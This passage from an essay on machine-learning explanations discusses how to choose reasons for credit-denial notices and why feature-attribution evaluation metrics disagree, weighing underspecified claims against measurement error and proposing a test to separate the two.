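A notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. If two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the two agencies' reports, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports some choices and leaves others unresolved. A lender could abuse this by choosing whichever defensible method produced the least awkward reasons. They recommend publishing the choices and the case for them, which would at least let others challenge them.

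### Bad instruments

A simpler explanation is that some measures are inaccurate. In the deletion test, for example, the score falls partly because the altered image looks unnatural, which *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) confirmed with random masking. When Rong and colleagues reduced the clues given by the shape of the removed regions, different versions of the removal test agreed better. This change could not have reduced a disagreement that came from testing different claims, so some of the disagreement was measurement error. Song and colleagues found that the improved test still favours smooth maps, so some error remains.

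Optimising for a measure can also make it a less reliable test. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, criticise a method that guides its explanations with a reward trained on the measure used to evaluate it. They scored 15 methods on nine measures, and their own version of Integrated Gradients came first on seven. A lead across several measures is less likely to depend on the faults of any one of them. But counting wins is a mistake if the measures test different claims.

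Both accounts are probably right about part of the disagreement. Researchers could estimate how much each explains by changing details of the test that don't affect the claim being tested. For example, someone who says that a pixel matters usually doesn't have in mind a comparison with random colours rather than the average colour. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, switching between the two changed the ranking of methods, which suggests that the measure is unreliable. Switching the comparison from a typical applicant to one just above the threshold, however, changes the question being asked.

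Two measures of the same claim should also agree better than measures of different claims. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* reports much higher correlations on ImageNet between versions of one measure than between most pairs of different measures. This supports Shanklin and colleagues, although the correlation between two versions of one measure can be as low as 0.54, so the measures could still contain a lot of error. The versions also share most of their procedure, so they would agree to some extent even if they measured nothing useful.

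None of the comparisons above varied the overlap between features independently of how closely the altered inputs resembled the training data. An experiment that did could start with networks whose features contribute separately. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness must agree for these networks, so any conflict would come from how they were measured. Researchers could then add overlapping features, like the two credit reports, while keeping the altered inputs similar to the training data. If the measures disagree because the requirement is underspecified, the disagreement should grow with the overlap. If poor measurement is the cause, it should grow as the altered inputs become less like the training data, even when the overlap stays the same.
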